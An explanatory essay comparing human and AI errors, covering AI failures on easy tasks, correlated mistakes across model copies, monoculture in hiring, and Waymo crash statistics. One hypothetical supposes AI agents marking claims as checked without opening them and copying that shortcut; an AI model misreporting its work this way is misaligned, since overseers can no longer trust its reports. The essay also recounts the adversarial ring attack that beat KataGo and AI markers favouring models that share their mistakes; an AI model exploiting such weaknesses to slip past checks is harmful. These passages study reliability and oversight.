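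The researchers scored how well predicted human expectations matched eight models' actual answers. When a wrongly trusted answer counted the same as a wrongly doubted one, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569. When they weighted the score for a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379, but the best model scored only 0.013 higher. The human expectations came from a small model's predictions, not directly from people.

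The researchers ran a smaller test that compared people and models more directly. They collected answers to chemistry and logic questions from 15 people and from language models. Participants saw one answer, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and predicted whether the same source would get another question right. Their predictions were better when the answers came from people. When they were confident that an answer would be right, they were more often correct about a person than about a model. The test covered only two kinds of question, but there is little other direct evidence that people can foresee human errors better than AI errors.

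One explanation is that people treat an AI system as a kind of person. In an experiment in *Human Learning about AI* (2024), ChatGPT's success on a set of maths tasks was uncorrelated with how hard people found them. Participants still relied heavily on human difficulty to predict its success, even after seeing many results. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people also expect an AI agent's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. That expectation is often reasonable for people, since someone who can solve differential equations can almost certainly add.

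### Easy questions that models get wrong

Early language models fell far short of that expectation. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text. It scored each question from 0 to 100 by the percentage of people expected to fail it, and tried 15 natural phrasings of each task.

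On average, the models got fewer questions right as the questions got harder for people, so human difficulty was a fairly good guide to where they would fail. That counts against Schneier and Sanders's claim that AI mistakes come at seemingly random times. But with few exceptions, there was no level of difficulty at which people could rely on the models' answers. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. A model that could add 50-digit numbers might still get "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, then get it right when the user typed "3913 + 92 =".

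The newer models also declined fewer questions, giving plausible wrong answers instead. Volunteers who marked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as hard. Zhou and colleagues concluded that relying on human oversight was hazardous.

Both 2024 studies are now out of date. Zhou and colleagues left out models that call tools such as calculators or use sophisticated reasoning techniques, as current systems routinely do. The decline in abstention has also reversed in some models, such as gpt-5-thinking-mini, which often abstains.

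Some apparent failures on easy questions came from flaws in the tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) removed wrong answer keys and ambiguous questions from simple tests. On one test, the average number of errors per model fell from 56.2 to 9.9, though on another it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. After the cleaning, almost every model still made mistakes on almost every test.

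Leading models can still fail on things that people find trivial. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) consists of 85 visual puzzles of 17 kinds, such as counting the connected parts of a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved 3 (3.5%). Three people are a small baseline, and models released since July may do better.

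These failures clustered by kind of puzzle, with GPT-5.5 getting every puzzle wrong in 11 of the 17 kinds. Anyone who had seen it fail one of those puzzles could have predicted that it would fail others of the same kind, much as with the steady agent. But nobody would have predicted these failures from Fable 5's strong results in reasoning and coding.

It seems that people can foresee many AI failures by measurement, but that guessing from general impressions works badly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), for example, rated how much each task demanded of various general abilities, and trained a separate program to predict from those ratings whether a model would succeed. The program predicted individual results well, even on benchmarks it had not seen. This method gives users a better guide than how difficult humans find a task, provided that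 someone has done the rating.

Knowing where an AI system is reliable can be very valuable. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model of AI systems that are excellent at some tasks and poor at similar-looking ones. In it, productivity depends on both the system's average quality and whether users can find the areas where it is reliable. People also seem to predict their own performance better than their performance with AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected simple tasks to take them 99 seconds without help, and they took 94. With AI, they expected 43 seconds and took 86. The study measured time, not errors, so it is only weak evidence that people would predict AI errors as poorly.

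### New wording and unfamiliar cases

A rare input is a case unlike most of those a person or system has met before. The mildest kind is a familiar request in unfamiliar words. Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task's instructions five times without changing their meaning, then divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. On the tracker, these ratios run from 0.76 to 0.96. The agent with the best overall reliability scored 0.84, so rewording cut its accuracy by about a sixth. By contrast, most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed the data format. The researchers capped the ratio at 1, so chance can lower it but can't raise it above 1, which makes agents look slightly more sensitive to rewording than they are.

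*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) used a stricter test, in which a model gets credit only if it follows ten variants of the same instruction. On one type of instruction, about word counts, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88% and the smaller Qwen3-32B from 83% to 40%. If the result on each variant had been independent of the others, GPT-5 would have fallen to about 66% (0.96¹⁰) and Qwen3-32B to about 16%. The models therefore tended to fail on the same instructions, whatever the wording, which is better for users than failures that change with the wording. Neither study gave its variants to people, whose answers can also change with the wording.

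Unfamiliar material is harder to study because someone has to know what the model has seen before. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), AI systems carried out social science research with and without checkpoints where a person could stop the work. The checkpoints helped most with a historical dataset with unusual conventions that few publications had used, and less with well-known health surveys. This fits the idea that models do worse on material that is rare in their training text, but the researchers did not measure that directly. Image recognition models had similar trouble with the new photographs in ImageNetV2, as do robotaxis in unusual road situations.

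Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a benchmark score can't predict how often a given user will see failures, because users bring different mixes of tasks. For example, if an agent always succeeds on 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the other 20, its overall success rate is 80%, but a user who draws half their requests from those 20 tasks would see it fail half the time.

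Zhao illustrates the opposite case with an old study of IBM software. About a third of the software's faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these would prevent one failure in 50 years, while removing a single fault that shows up every five years would prevent ten. An AI system can therefore have many strange blind spots and still be dependable in ordinary use, as long as nobody deliberately looks for them.

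### Beating a superhuman Go program

In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for failures in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

The attacker won by leading KataGo into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. KataGo would form a large ring of stones, and the attacker would slowly surround the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

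KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Pelrine and Gleave, tested that repair, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some repairs stopped the original attack, but none held up against newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring trick. Fixing the known examples had not taught the programs the general idea that a ring of stones can be in danger.

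Nobody has tested human experts the way KataGo was tested, so we don't know whether they have a similar weakness. The attackers played an enormous number of games against an opponent that never learned from its losses, which isn't possible with a person. People do have blind spots, which conjurors and con artists exploit. The clearer difference is that a professional who lost to the ring trick would watch for it afterwards, whereas KataGo kept losing to Pelrine. KataGo's failure was therefore very easy to foresee once it had been found.

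### Rare targets that people miss

People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The targets were no harder to see when they were rare, so the effect is separate from the vigilance decrement that Mackworth measured.

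In 2007 Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued that many misses of rare targets were slips. People who repeatedly answer "no" may press the key before they can stop themselves, and in their experiment the effect largely vanished when people could correct their last answer. But Wolfe's group then found that with harder pictures, modelled on X-rays of luggage, people kept missing rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Searchers seem to demand more evidence before answering "yes" when they expect the answer to be "no".

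Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained American airport screeners on simulated bags. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. In another study published that year, Karla Evans and colleagues added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

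David Gur and colleagues reported no loss of skill in a 2003 study, in which radiologists distinguished abnormal chest X-rays from normal ones equally well whether 2% or 28% were abnormal. This is compatible with the other results because Gur's measure captures how well radiologists can rank the images, which wouldn't change if they only became more reluctant to call an image abnormal.

This reluctance can even lower the overall error rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 bags contain a weapon. Missing 30% of the weapons instead of 7% adds about two errors. If the same reluctance also cuts the false alarm rate by one percentage point, it removes about ten. The screener then makes fewer errors in total but misses more weapons, so anyone comparing error rates would wrongly count the change as an improvement.

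Because the effect is predictable, airports and hospitals can plan for it. Many airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see, partly to keep them expecting threats. In Wolfe's study, the new screeners did better on rare threats after a short period in which threats were common and they received feedback.

### Who handles rare cases worse?

Whether rare weapons are a bigger problem for people or for a detection program probably depends on what "rare" means. A weapon of a familiar type that turns up once in 10,000 bags is a problem mainly for people, who get used to answering "no". A program with a fixed threshold will catch the same share of such weapons whether they are in half the bags or almost none. A weapon of an unfamiliar type is probably a bigger problem for the program, because a person who has never seen a gun made of plastic parts may still work out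 what the parts are for.

Machines can pick up a similar bias towards "no" from their training. If only one training image in a thousand contains a weapon, a program trained only for overall accuracy can be right on 99.9% of those images by never reporting one. Engineers can correct this before the program goes into use by giving missed weapons more weight in training. Managers of human screeners have to keep working against the bias for as long as the screeners do the job.

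It is less clear whether language models, like people, are more likely to miss fraud when it is rare. A model that reads 500 insurance claims in one long session might start to expect the next claim to be ordinary, as a tired clerk would. A model that reads each claim in a fresh session can't do so, because it has no memory of the others. There seems to be no good published comparison of people and current models on this point. A fair test would give both the same two sets of claims, one with fraud in half of the claims and one with fraud in 1% of them, and would include a few types of fraud that neither had seen before.

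## What changes when every copy makes the same mistake?

If one clerk in an insurance office can't recognise a new kind of fraud, a colleague at the next desk may still catch it. If the office uses 100 copies of one AI model and the model can't recognise that fraud, none of the copies will catch it. Both offices could have the same error rate over a year, but the AI system's errors would be more likely to occur together, and asking another copy for a second opinion would help much less.

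### The same average with a different spread

Suppose that 100 workers each handle one claim a day, and that each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. The office then makes one error a day on average, however closely the workers' errors are connected. The connection affects how far the daily number strays from that average. The usual measure of this is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean:

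variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

Here *n* is the number of workers, *p* is each worker's chance of an error, and ρ (rho) is the correlation (phi) between any two workers' errors. Each worker adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the total number of errors, and each pair of workers adds 2ρ*p*(1 − *p*). A hundred workers make 4,950 pairs, so even a weak correlation has a large effect.

| Error correlation | Average errors a day | Variance | Days with no errors | Days with ten or more errors |
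|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 37% | 1 in 13 million |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.8 | 79% | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 99 | 99% | 1% |

The correlation determines the variance but not the pattern of good and bad days. The last two figures in the middle row are therefore based on the assumption that each day has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a common way to model rates that vary. If the correlation is 1, the office makes no errors on 99 days in 100 and gets all 100 claims wrong on the other day.

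If workers' errors are independent, the share of claims that go wrong gets steadier as the office grows. But if the correlation between their errors is 0.1, the share is only as steady with 100 workers as it would be with about nine independent ones, and adding more workers can never make it steadier than it would be with ten. This limit matters more for AI than for people because extra copies are easy to add.

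Whether bunched errors are worse depends on how they are corrected and how the work is used. If each wrong claim costs the same to correct, bunching doesn't change the yearly cost. But if the office can correct only ten claims a day, 100 errors at once will take it ten days. Correlation helps when a single error ruins the whole job. If a report needs 100 correct figures, one from each of 100 workers with a 1% error rate, it will be free of errors 37% of the time if the workers' errors are independent and 99% of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

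### When the backup fails too

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many units fail together because they share one fault. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama was checking for air leaks with a candle and accidentally set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled several safety systems that were meant to back each other up, because their cables ran close together.

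Engineers often allow for this by estimating what share of a unit's failures have a cause that would also disable its backup. If a pump fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, the pump and its backup will fail together about 0.11% of the time. If their failures were independent, the figure would be 0.01%.

A second reviewer is also a kind of backup. If two reviewers each miss 1% of errors, the chance that both miss the same one is

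*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose two reviewers each miss 1% of errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss 0.01% of errors. If their misses had a correlation of 0.6, both would miss about 0.6%, sixty times as many, and the second reviewer would catch only about four in ten of the errors that the first one missed.

An error correlation of 0.6 is realistic for AI models, since *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found 0.60 between two models from different companies. THERP's formula for a person whose work depends heavily on a colleague's is equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. A second AI model may therefore be no better as a check than a nurse who countersigns a dose after seeing a trusted colleague's signature. But the 0.60 comes from hard questions that AI models often got wrong, and the correlation could be quite different on a task with a 1% error rate.

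Copies of the same model don't always make errors together, because an agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. One agent on Princeton's reliability tracker had 80% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.85, which works out to an error correlation of about 0.7 between two runs of the same task. The tests were different, but this is not much higher than the 0.60 between models from different companies, so a model from another company might not be much more independent than a second copy.

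### How alike are models from different companies?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors among more than 350 models. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| | Helm | HuggingFace |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
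| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, when both were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if they picked wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

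Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies. In the Helm data, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 13.5 points higher. In the HuggingFace data, having the same developer added 6.6 points, and the same accuracy difference added about 5.

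*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a version of kappa that counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. This measure compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible answer, then subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. The models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so the researchers doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

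The models may share fewer flaws than these results suggest. The 33% chance rate assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting, but a good multiple-choice question usually has one wrong answer that attracts most people who don't know the right one. Two people might therefore also choose the same wrong answer on far more than a third of the questions they both get wrong.

Faulty answer keys are probably a bigger problem. If the official answer is wrong, all the models that know the right answer will seem to make the same mistake. As models improve, a larger share of their apparent mistakes comes from the key. On one of the simple tests that researchers cleaned up, removing the bad questions eliminated most of the models' apparent mistakes. Faulty keys could therefore explain part of the rise in similarity among accurate models, but they can't easily explain why models from the same developer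 are more alike. Both studies also used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old.

### When one model marks another

Companies often use AI models to mark other models' answers, because people are slow and expensive. If the marker shares the other model's mistakes, it will accept them, and the measured error rate will be too low. Kim and colleagues found that marking models overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same developer. The marking models also underestimated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong when they would have answered differently.

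Goel and colleagues found the same favouritism between models from different developers. They had nine models mark other models' written answers as right or wrong without seeing the reference answers. The nine models tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy.

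In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%, so anyone relying on those marks would have chosen the worse model. The solution is to have people check a sample of the marks for each pair of models.

### Every employer with the same model

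Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision makers algorithmic monoculture. Hiring is their usual example because an applicant rejected by one employer can normally try another. Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs and job descriptions. Up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same job, and each firm interviewed its top quarter.

If the 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interviews at all. When each firm used an AI model chosen at random, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model that always gave the same ranking, the same 25% of applicants would have got every interview and the other 75% would have got none.

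The models may still have treated the 20% fairly. Twenty firms with perfect judgement would also agree on the best quarter and reject everyone else. Exclusion is unjust when it comes from a shared error, such as undervaluing an unfamiliar qualification, because the applicant then has nowhere else to go. We can't tell from the number of rejections how often this happens.

Monoculture can also hurt employers. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that firms can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement. A second firm choosing from the same ranking adds no new information. But Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, two of Kim's co-authors, have argued that monoculture can benefit applicants on average. A similar number of people get jobs either way, but under monoculture those who get offers tend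 to get several and can choose between them.

### Three AI forecasters, or one?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) is the most striking evidence that different models make the same errors, but its comparison with people is wrong. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the chance of "yes" on 568 questions whose answers were already known, all from the forecasting website Metaculus. A forecast's error was its distance from the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so a 70% forecast for something that didn't happen had an error of 0.7.

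The errors of any two models correlated at 0.77 on average. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively "a single oracle with noise", worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. The standard formula, *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], gives about 1.2 for *n* = 3 and ρ = 0.77.

For comparison, Spiro puts the error correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, a figure he did not measure but took from a 2014 paper by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. That paper used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists predict American growth and inflation, according to *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) estimated the error correlations in the same survey at 0.80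 to 0.84 for growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation, depending on how far ahead the economists were forecasting. On growth, the economists' errors were at least as correlated as those of Spiro's three models.

Correlations between people's errors can be lower when ordinary people guess. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, had 152 people estimate the dates of 40 historical events. The average correlation between two people's errors was 0.07 to 0.18, depending on whether the researchers told them to think carefully, to use their intuition or neither. When one person used intuition and the other careful thought, it was −0.03. Spiro's range therefore fits people guessing dates much better than it fits experts forecasting the economy.

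The way that Spiro measured error also makes high correlations almost inevitable. Nobody can know whether most future events will happen, and every forecaster on a question faces the same outcome. Imagine two forecasters who each toss a coin on every question to choose between 20% and 80%, with half the questions resolving "yes". Their forecasts have nothing to do with each other, but their errors would correlate at about 0.74:

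0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) ≈ 0.74

Here 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes, which are the same for both forecasters, and 0.09 is the variance of each one's forecasts. If they chose between forecasts of 40% and 60%, the correlation would be 0.96. A date estimate has no such random outcome, so the human and AI figures measure different things.

The models may still share many mistakes. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" on average, and averaging their forecasts would reduce their squared error only a little. But we can't tell from the 0.77 correlation how much of it comes from the models and how much from the unpredictability of events. A fairer test would calculate the same correlation for individual human forecasters on the same 568 questions.

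### People share mistakes too

One person's error can have wide effects when many people depend on the same system. In April 2026 the technology writer Om Malik suggested that a person's mistake is usually local, while a model that learns something wrong can repeat it everywhere. But his own examples include the 2021 Facebook outage, in which one command took down Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for about six hours.

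Different people also make the same errors. Diebold and colleagues attribute the similarity between economists' errors partly to their having much the same information. Averaging five economists' growth forecasts for the next quarter reduced the squared error by about 16%, and averaging fifteen reduced it by about 18%. If the errors had been independent, averaging five would have reduced it by 80%. The errors of formal models were no more independent before modern AI. *Combining Economic Forecasts* (Clemen and Winkler, 1986) compared the American economic models of four organisations and found error correlations of 0.82 to 0.96.

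Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared mistakes by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986. Students at two American universities, working independently from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem. The researchers then ran each version on a million test cases.

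The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Although the programmers worked separately, some made equivalent logical errors in the same difficult parts of the problem, so their programs' failures were not independent.

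Voting between programs can still be worthwhile. Joint failures were few, and most voting groups made from the 27 programs would be more reliable than a typical single program. Knight and Leveson's result only shows that engineers can't calculate a group's reliability by multiplying the individual failure rates.

Professions can be wrong together for much longer. For decades, most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, because they had learned it from textbooks and teachers. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren linked ulcers to a bacterium, but most doctors took years to accept this. A patient who asked for a second opinion in 1975 would probably have heard the same wrong explanation.

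Human disagreement does provide some protection. In the sentencing study in *Noise*, where judges' sentences for the same offender had a standard deviation of about 3.4 years, a harsh sentence from one judge would often have been shorter with another. *Noise* treats this variation as a fault, using the formula

overall error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the judges' average sentence is right, so that their overall error is 3.4², or about 11.6. A program that always gave two years too many would have an overall error of only 2², or 4. The program is better by this measure, and it treats everyone equally. But everyone would serve two extra years, and an appeal court that used the same program would find nothing wrong with the sentences. Which is preferable depends on whether someone outside the system can discover the bias.

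### Faults that spread

The errors discussed so far come from blind spots that every copy of a model has from the start, whether or not the copies ever communicate. Another kind of error starts with one worker and spreads to others through contact.

Suppose that each of 100 AI agents has a 1% chance a day of finding a shortcut, such as marking a claim as checked without opening the attached report. If the agents work separately, an average of one agent takes the shortcut each day. If they can see each other's work and all copy any shortcut one of them finds, the whole team takes it on about 63% of days (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so the average rises to about 63 agents a day. This is the worst case, since some agents might not copy the others.

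The variance formula doesn't cover copying, because it assumes that each worker's chance of an error stays the same. Copying raises the average error rate as well as the correlation between errors. An error rate measured by testing agents one at a time could therefore be far too low for the same agents working as a team.

The two kinds of fault also need different precautions. Keeping agents apart can stop a habit from spreading, but it does nothing about a blind spot they already share. Using a different model as a checker can help with the blind spot, to the extent that the models' errors are independent. But if the checker can see what the other agents are doing, it may pick up the habit too.

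People do copy bad behaviour from each other. In a 2009 experiment by Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely, students cheated more after seeing someone cheat openly, if that person seemed to come from their own university. They cheated less if the person wore a rival university's shirt. Dishonesty can therefore spread from a few employees through a workplace over time, although group loyalties may sometimes limit the spread.

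Errors could also spread from AI systems to the people who consult them. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect as people learned more about the likely outcome. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out some influence.

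### One repair for every copy

The main advantage of a shared fault is that the developer can correct it everywhere at once by replacing every copy of the model, much as driverless-car companies recall a whole fleet by updating its software. A clerk who learns from a mistake can tell colleagues, but each of them has to understand the lesson and remember it.

When every copy makes the same mistake, the fault can be found sooner, which can greatly reduce the total number of errors. Suppose that two offices each have 100 workers, who each handle 100 claims a day and get 1 in 1,000 wrong. The first office uses copies of one AI model with a single fault. The second employs clerks who each misunderstand a different rule. Both offices make ten errors a day. If a manager identifies and corrects a fault after seeing ten errors of the same kind, the AI model's fault is corrected after one day and ten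 errors. The clerks' faults take about 100 days to correct, by which time they have caused about 1,000 errors.

| | 100 copies, one fault | 100 clerks, a different fault each |
|---|---|---|
| Errors a day at first | 10 | 10 |
| Days until the manager has corrected every fault | 1 | 100 |
| Total errors by then | 10 | 1,000 |

The AI office does a hundred times better because all its errors are evidence of the same fault. But this requires the manager to collect the errors in one place and notice that they are alike. Companies that use the same model may each see only one or two errors and treat them as accidents. If nobody notices the harm for a year, both offices will make about 3,650 errors in that time.

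Some faults are also hard to fix, as KataGo's developers found with the ring trick. A fix that works on the reported cases may leave the underlying weakness in every copy.

A shared mistake can be corrected once for every copy, but that advantage disappears when the mistake does all its damage before anyone can respond. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers around the world. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had been affected. Many of them could no longer start normally, so staff had to repair them by hand, one at a time, which took far longer than withdrawing the update.

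Companies can limit such damage by giving a new version to a small share of users first. This catches faults that show up immediately, and would have caught CrowdStrike's, but it is much less useful for faults that only rare inputs trigger. If a fault affects 1 task in 100,000, a trial of 1,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of triggering it. A full release that handles a million tasks a day would trigger it about ten times on the first day.

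## Are driverless cars safer than human drivers, and what does the comparison leave out?

Of all jobs, driving has the best public records of mistakes by both people and AI. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes their crash rates next to an estimate for human drivers. Every car in a driverless fleet runs the same software, so a single faulty update or repair can reach all of them.

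### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Waymo's benchmark is an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from people | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
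| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

Waymo publishes the rates and percentage reductions, and the numbers of crashes can be calculated from them. The intervals here allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the benchmark as exact, which is a reasonable simplification because people drive billions of miles in these cities.

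The top row is based on only three crashes. If the cars' true rate would produce almost nine serious crashes on average over this distance, there would still be about a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. Even nine would be far below 58.

Crash rates include crashes regardless of who caused them. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. A crash like that counts against Waymo, and human drivers' records also include crashes they didn't cause.

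Waymo's mix of crashes also differs from that of human drivers. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the human benchmark. The gap was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 against 169 expected. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of the expected human ones. The published totals don't separate crashes where a Waymo hit the car in front from those where another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind.

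### How Waymo adjusts the human records

Crash records are more complete for driverless cars than for human drivers. Driverless-car companies must report even minor contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Human drivers often leave much more serious crashes unreported. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes and at least 60% of crashes that only damage property are not reported to police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which both sets of records cover better.

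The human benchmark for crashes causing any injury needs a correction because police don't hear about all of them. A national estimate puts the unreported share at 32%, though Waymo acknowledges that this may not fit these cities. If the estimate is right, the true number is the police figure divided by 0.68, which raises the benchmark from about 2.56 crashes per million miles to 3.77. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries and airbag deployments, so those benchmarks probably understate human crash rates slightly.

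Comparing Waymo with human drivers also requires counting crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles driven. A company's rate counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the matching human figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 would make a driverless fleet's crash rate look about 75% higher, relative to human drivers, than it is.

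Location matters as well. Suppose that people in a city do 20% of their driving downtown, where they have 8 crashes per million miles, and the rest in suburbs, where they have 2. The city's average is 3.2. Robotaxis that do 70% of their driving downtown and have 4 crashes per million miles would look worse than this average, even though people who drove the same mix of miles would have 6.2. Waymo adjusts for this by dividing each city into small areas and weighting each area's human crash rate by the miles Waymo's cars drive there.

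The choice of cities affects the overall result too.

| | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

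San Francisco accounts for 30% of the driverless miles but more than half of the crashes human drivers would be expected to have over the same miles. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction in crashes would be about 73%, which is still large. Driverless cars have fewer crashes to prevent in cities where people rarely crash.

Waymo doesn't adjust for time of day, because its figures for human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark will be too low if robotaxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, and too high if they do less. None of the cities gets much snow, so the comparison doesn't cover driving in snow.

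Another possible bias is that a robotaxi between passengers has nobody inside to get hurt, but this probably explains little of the difference. An airbag opens whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injury crashes.

Finally, the benchmark leaves out freeways, the American equivalent of motorways, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them for a useful comparison.

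### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate, saying its cars haven't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The numbers support this. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American traffic death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would produce three or four deaths. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as average, there would still be a 2% to 5% chance of no deaths.

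The count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three of Waymo's counted crashes were fatal. This doesn't prove an improvement, because the expected number of deaths is only three or four. The national rate includes freeways and rural roads, so it is only a rough guide to city driving.

There is indirect evidence that the cars would prevent deaths. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with simulated Waymo cars. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This makes sense, since many fatal crashes begin with speeding or drinking. But a simulation can only include the kinds of failure its designers thought of, and Waymo designed this one to test its own cars.

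### What other analyses add

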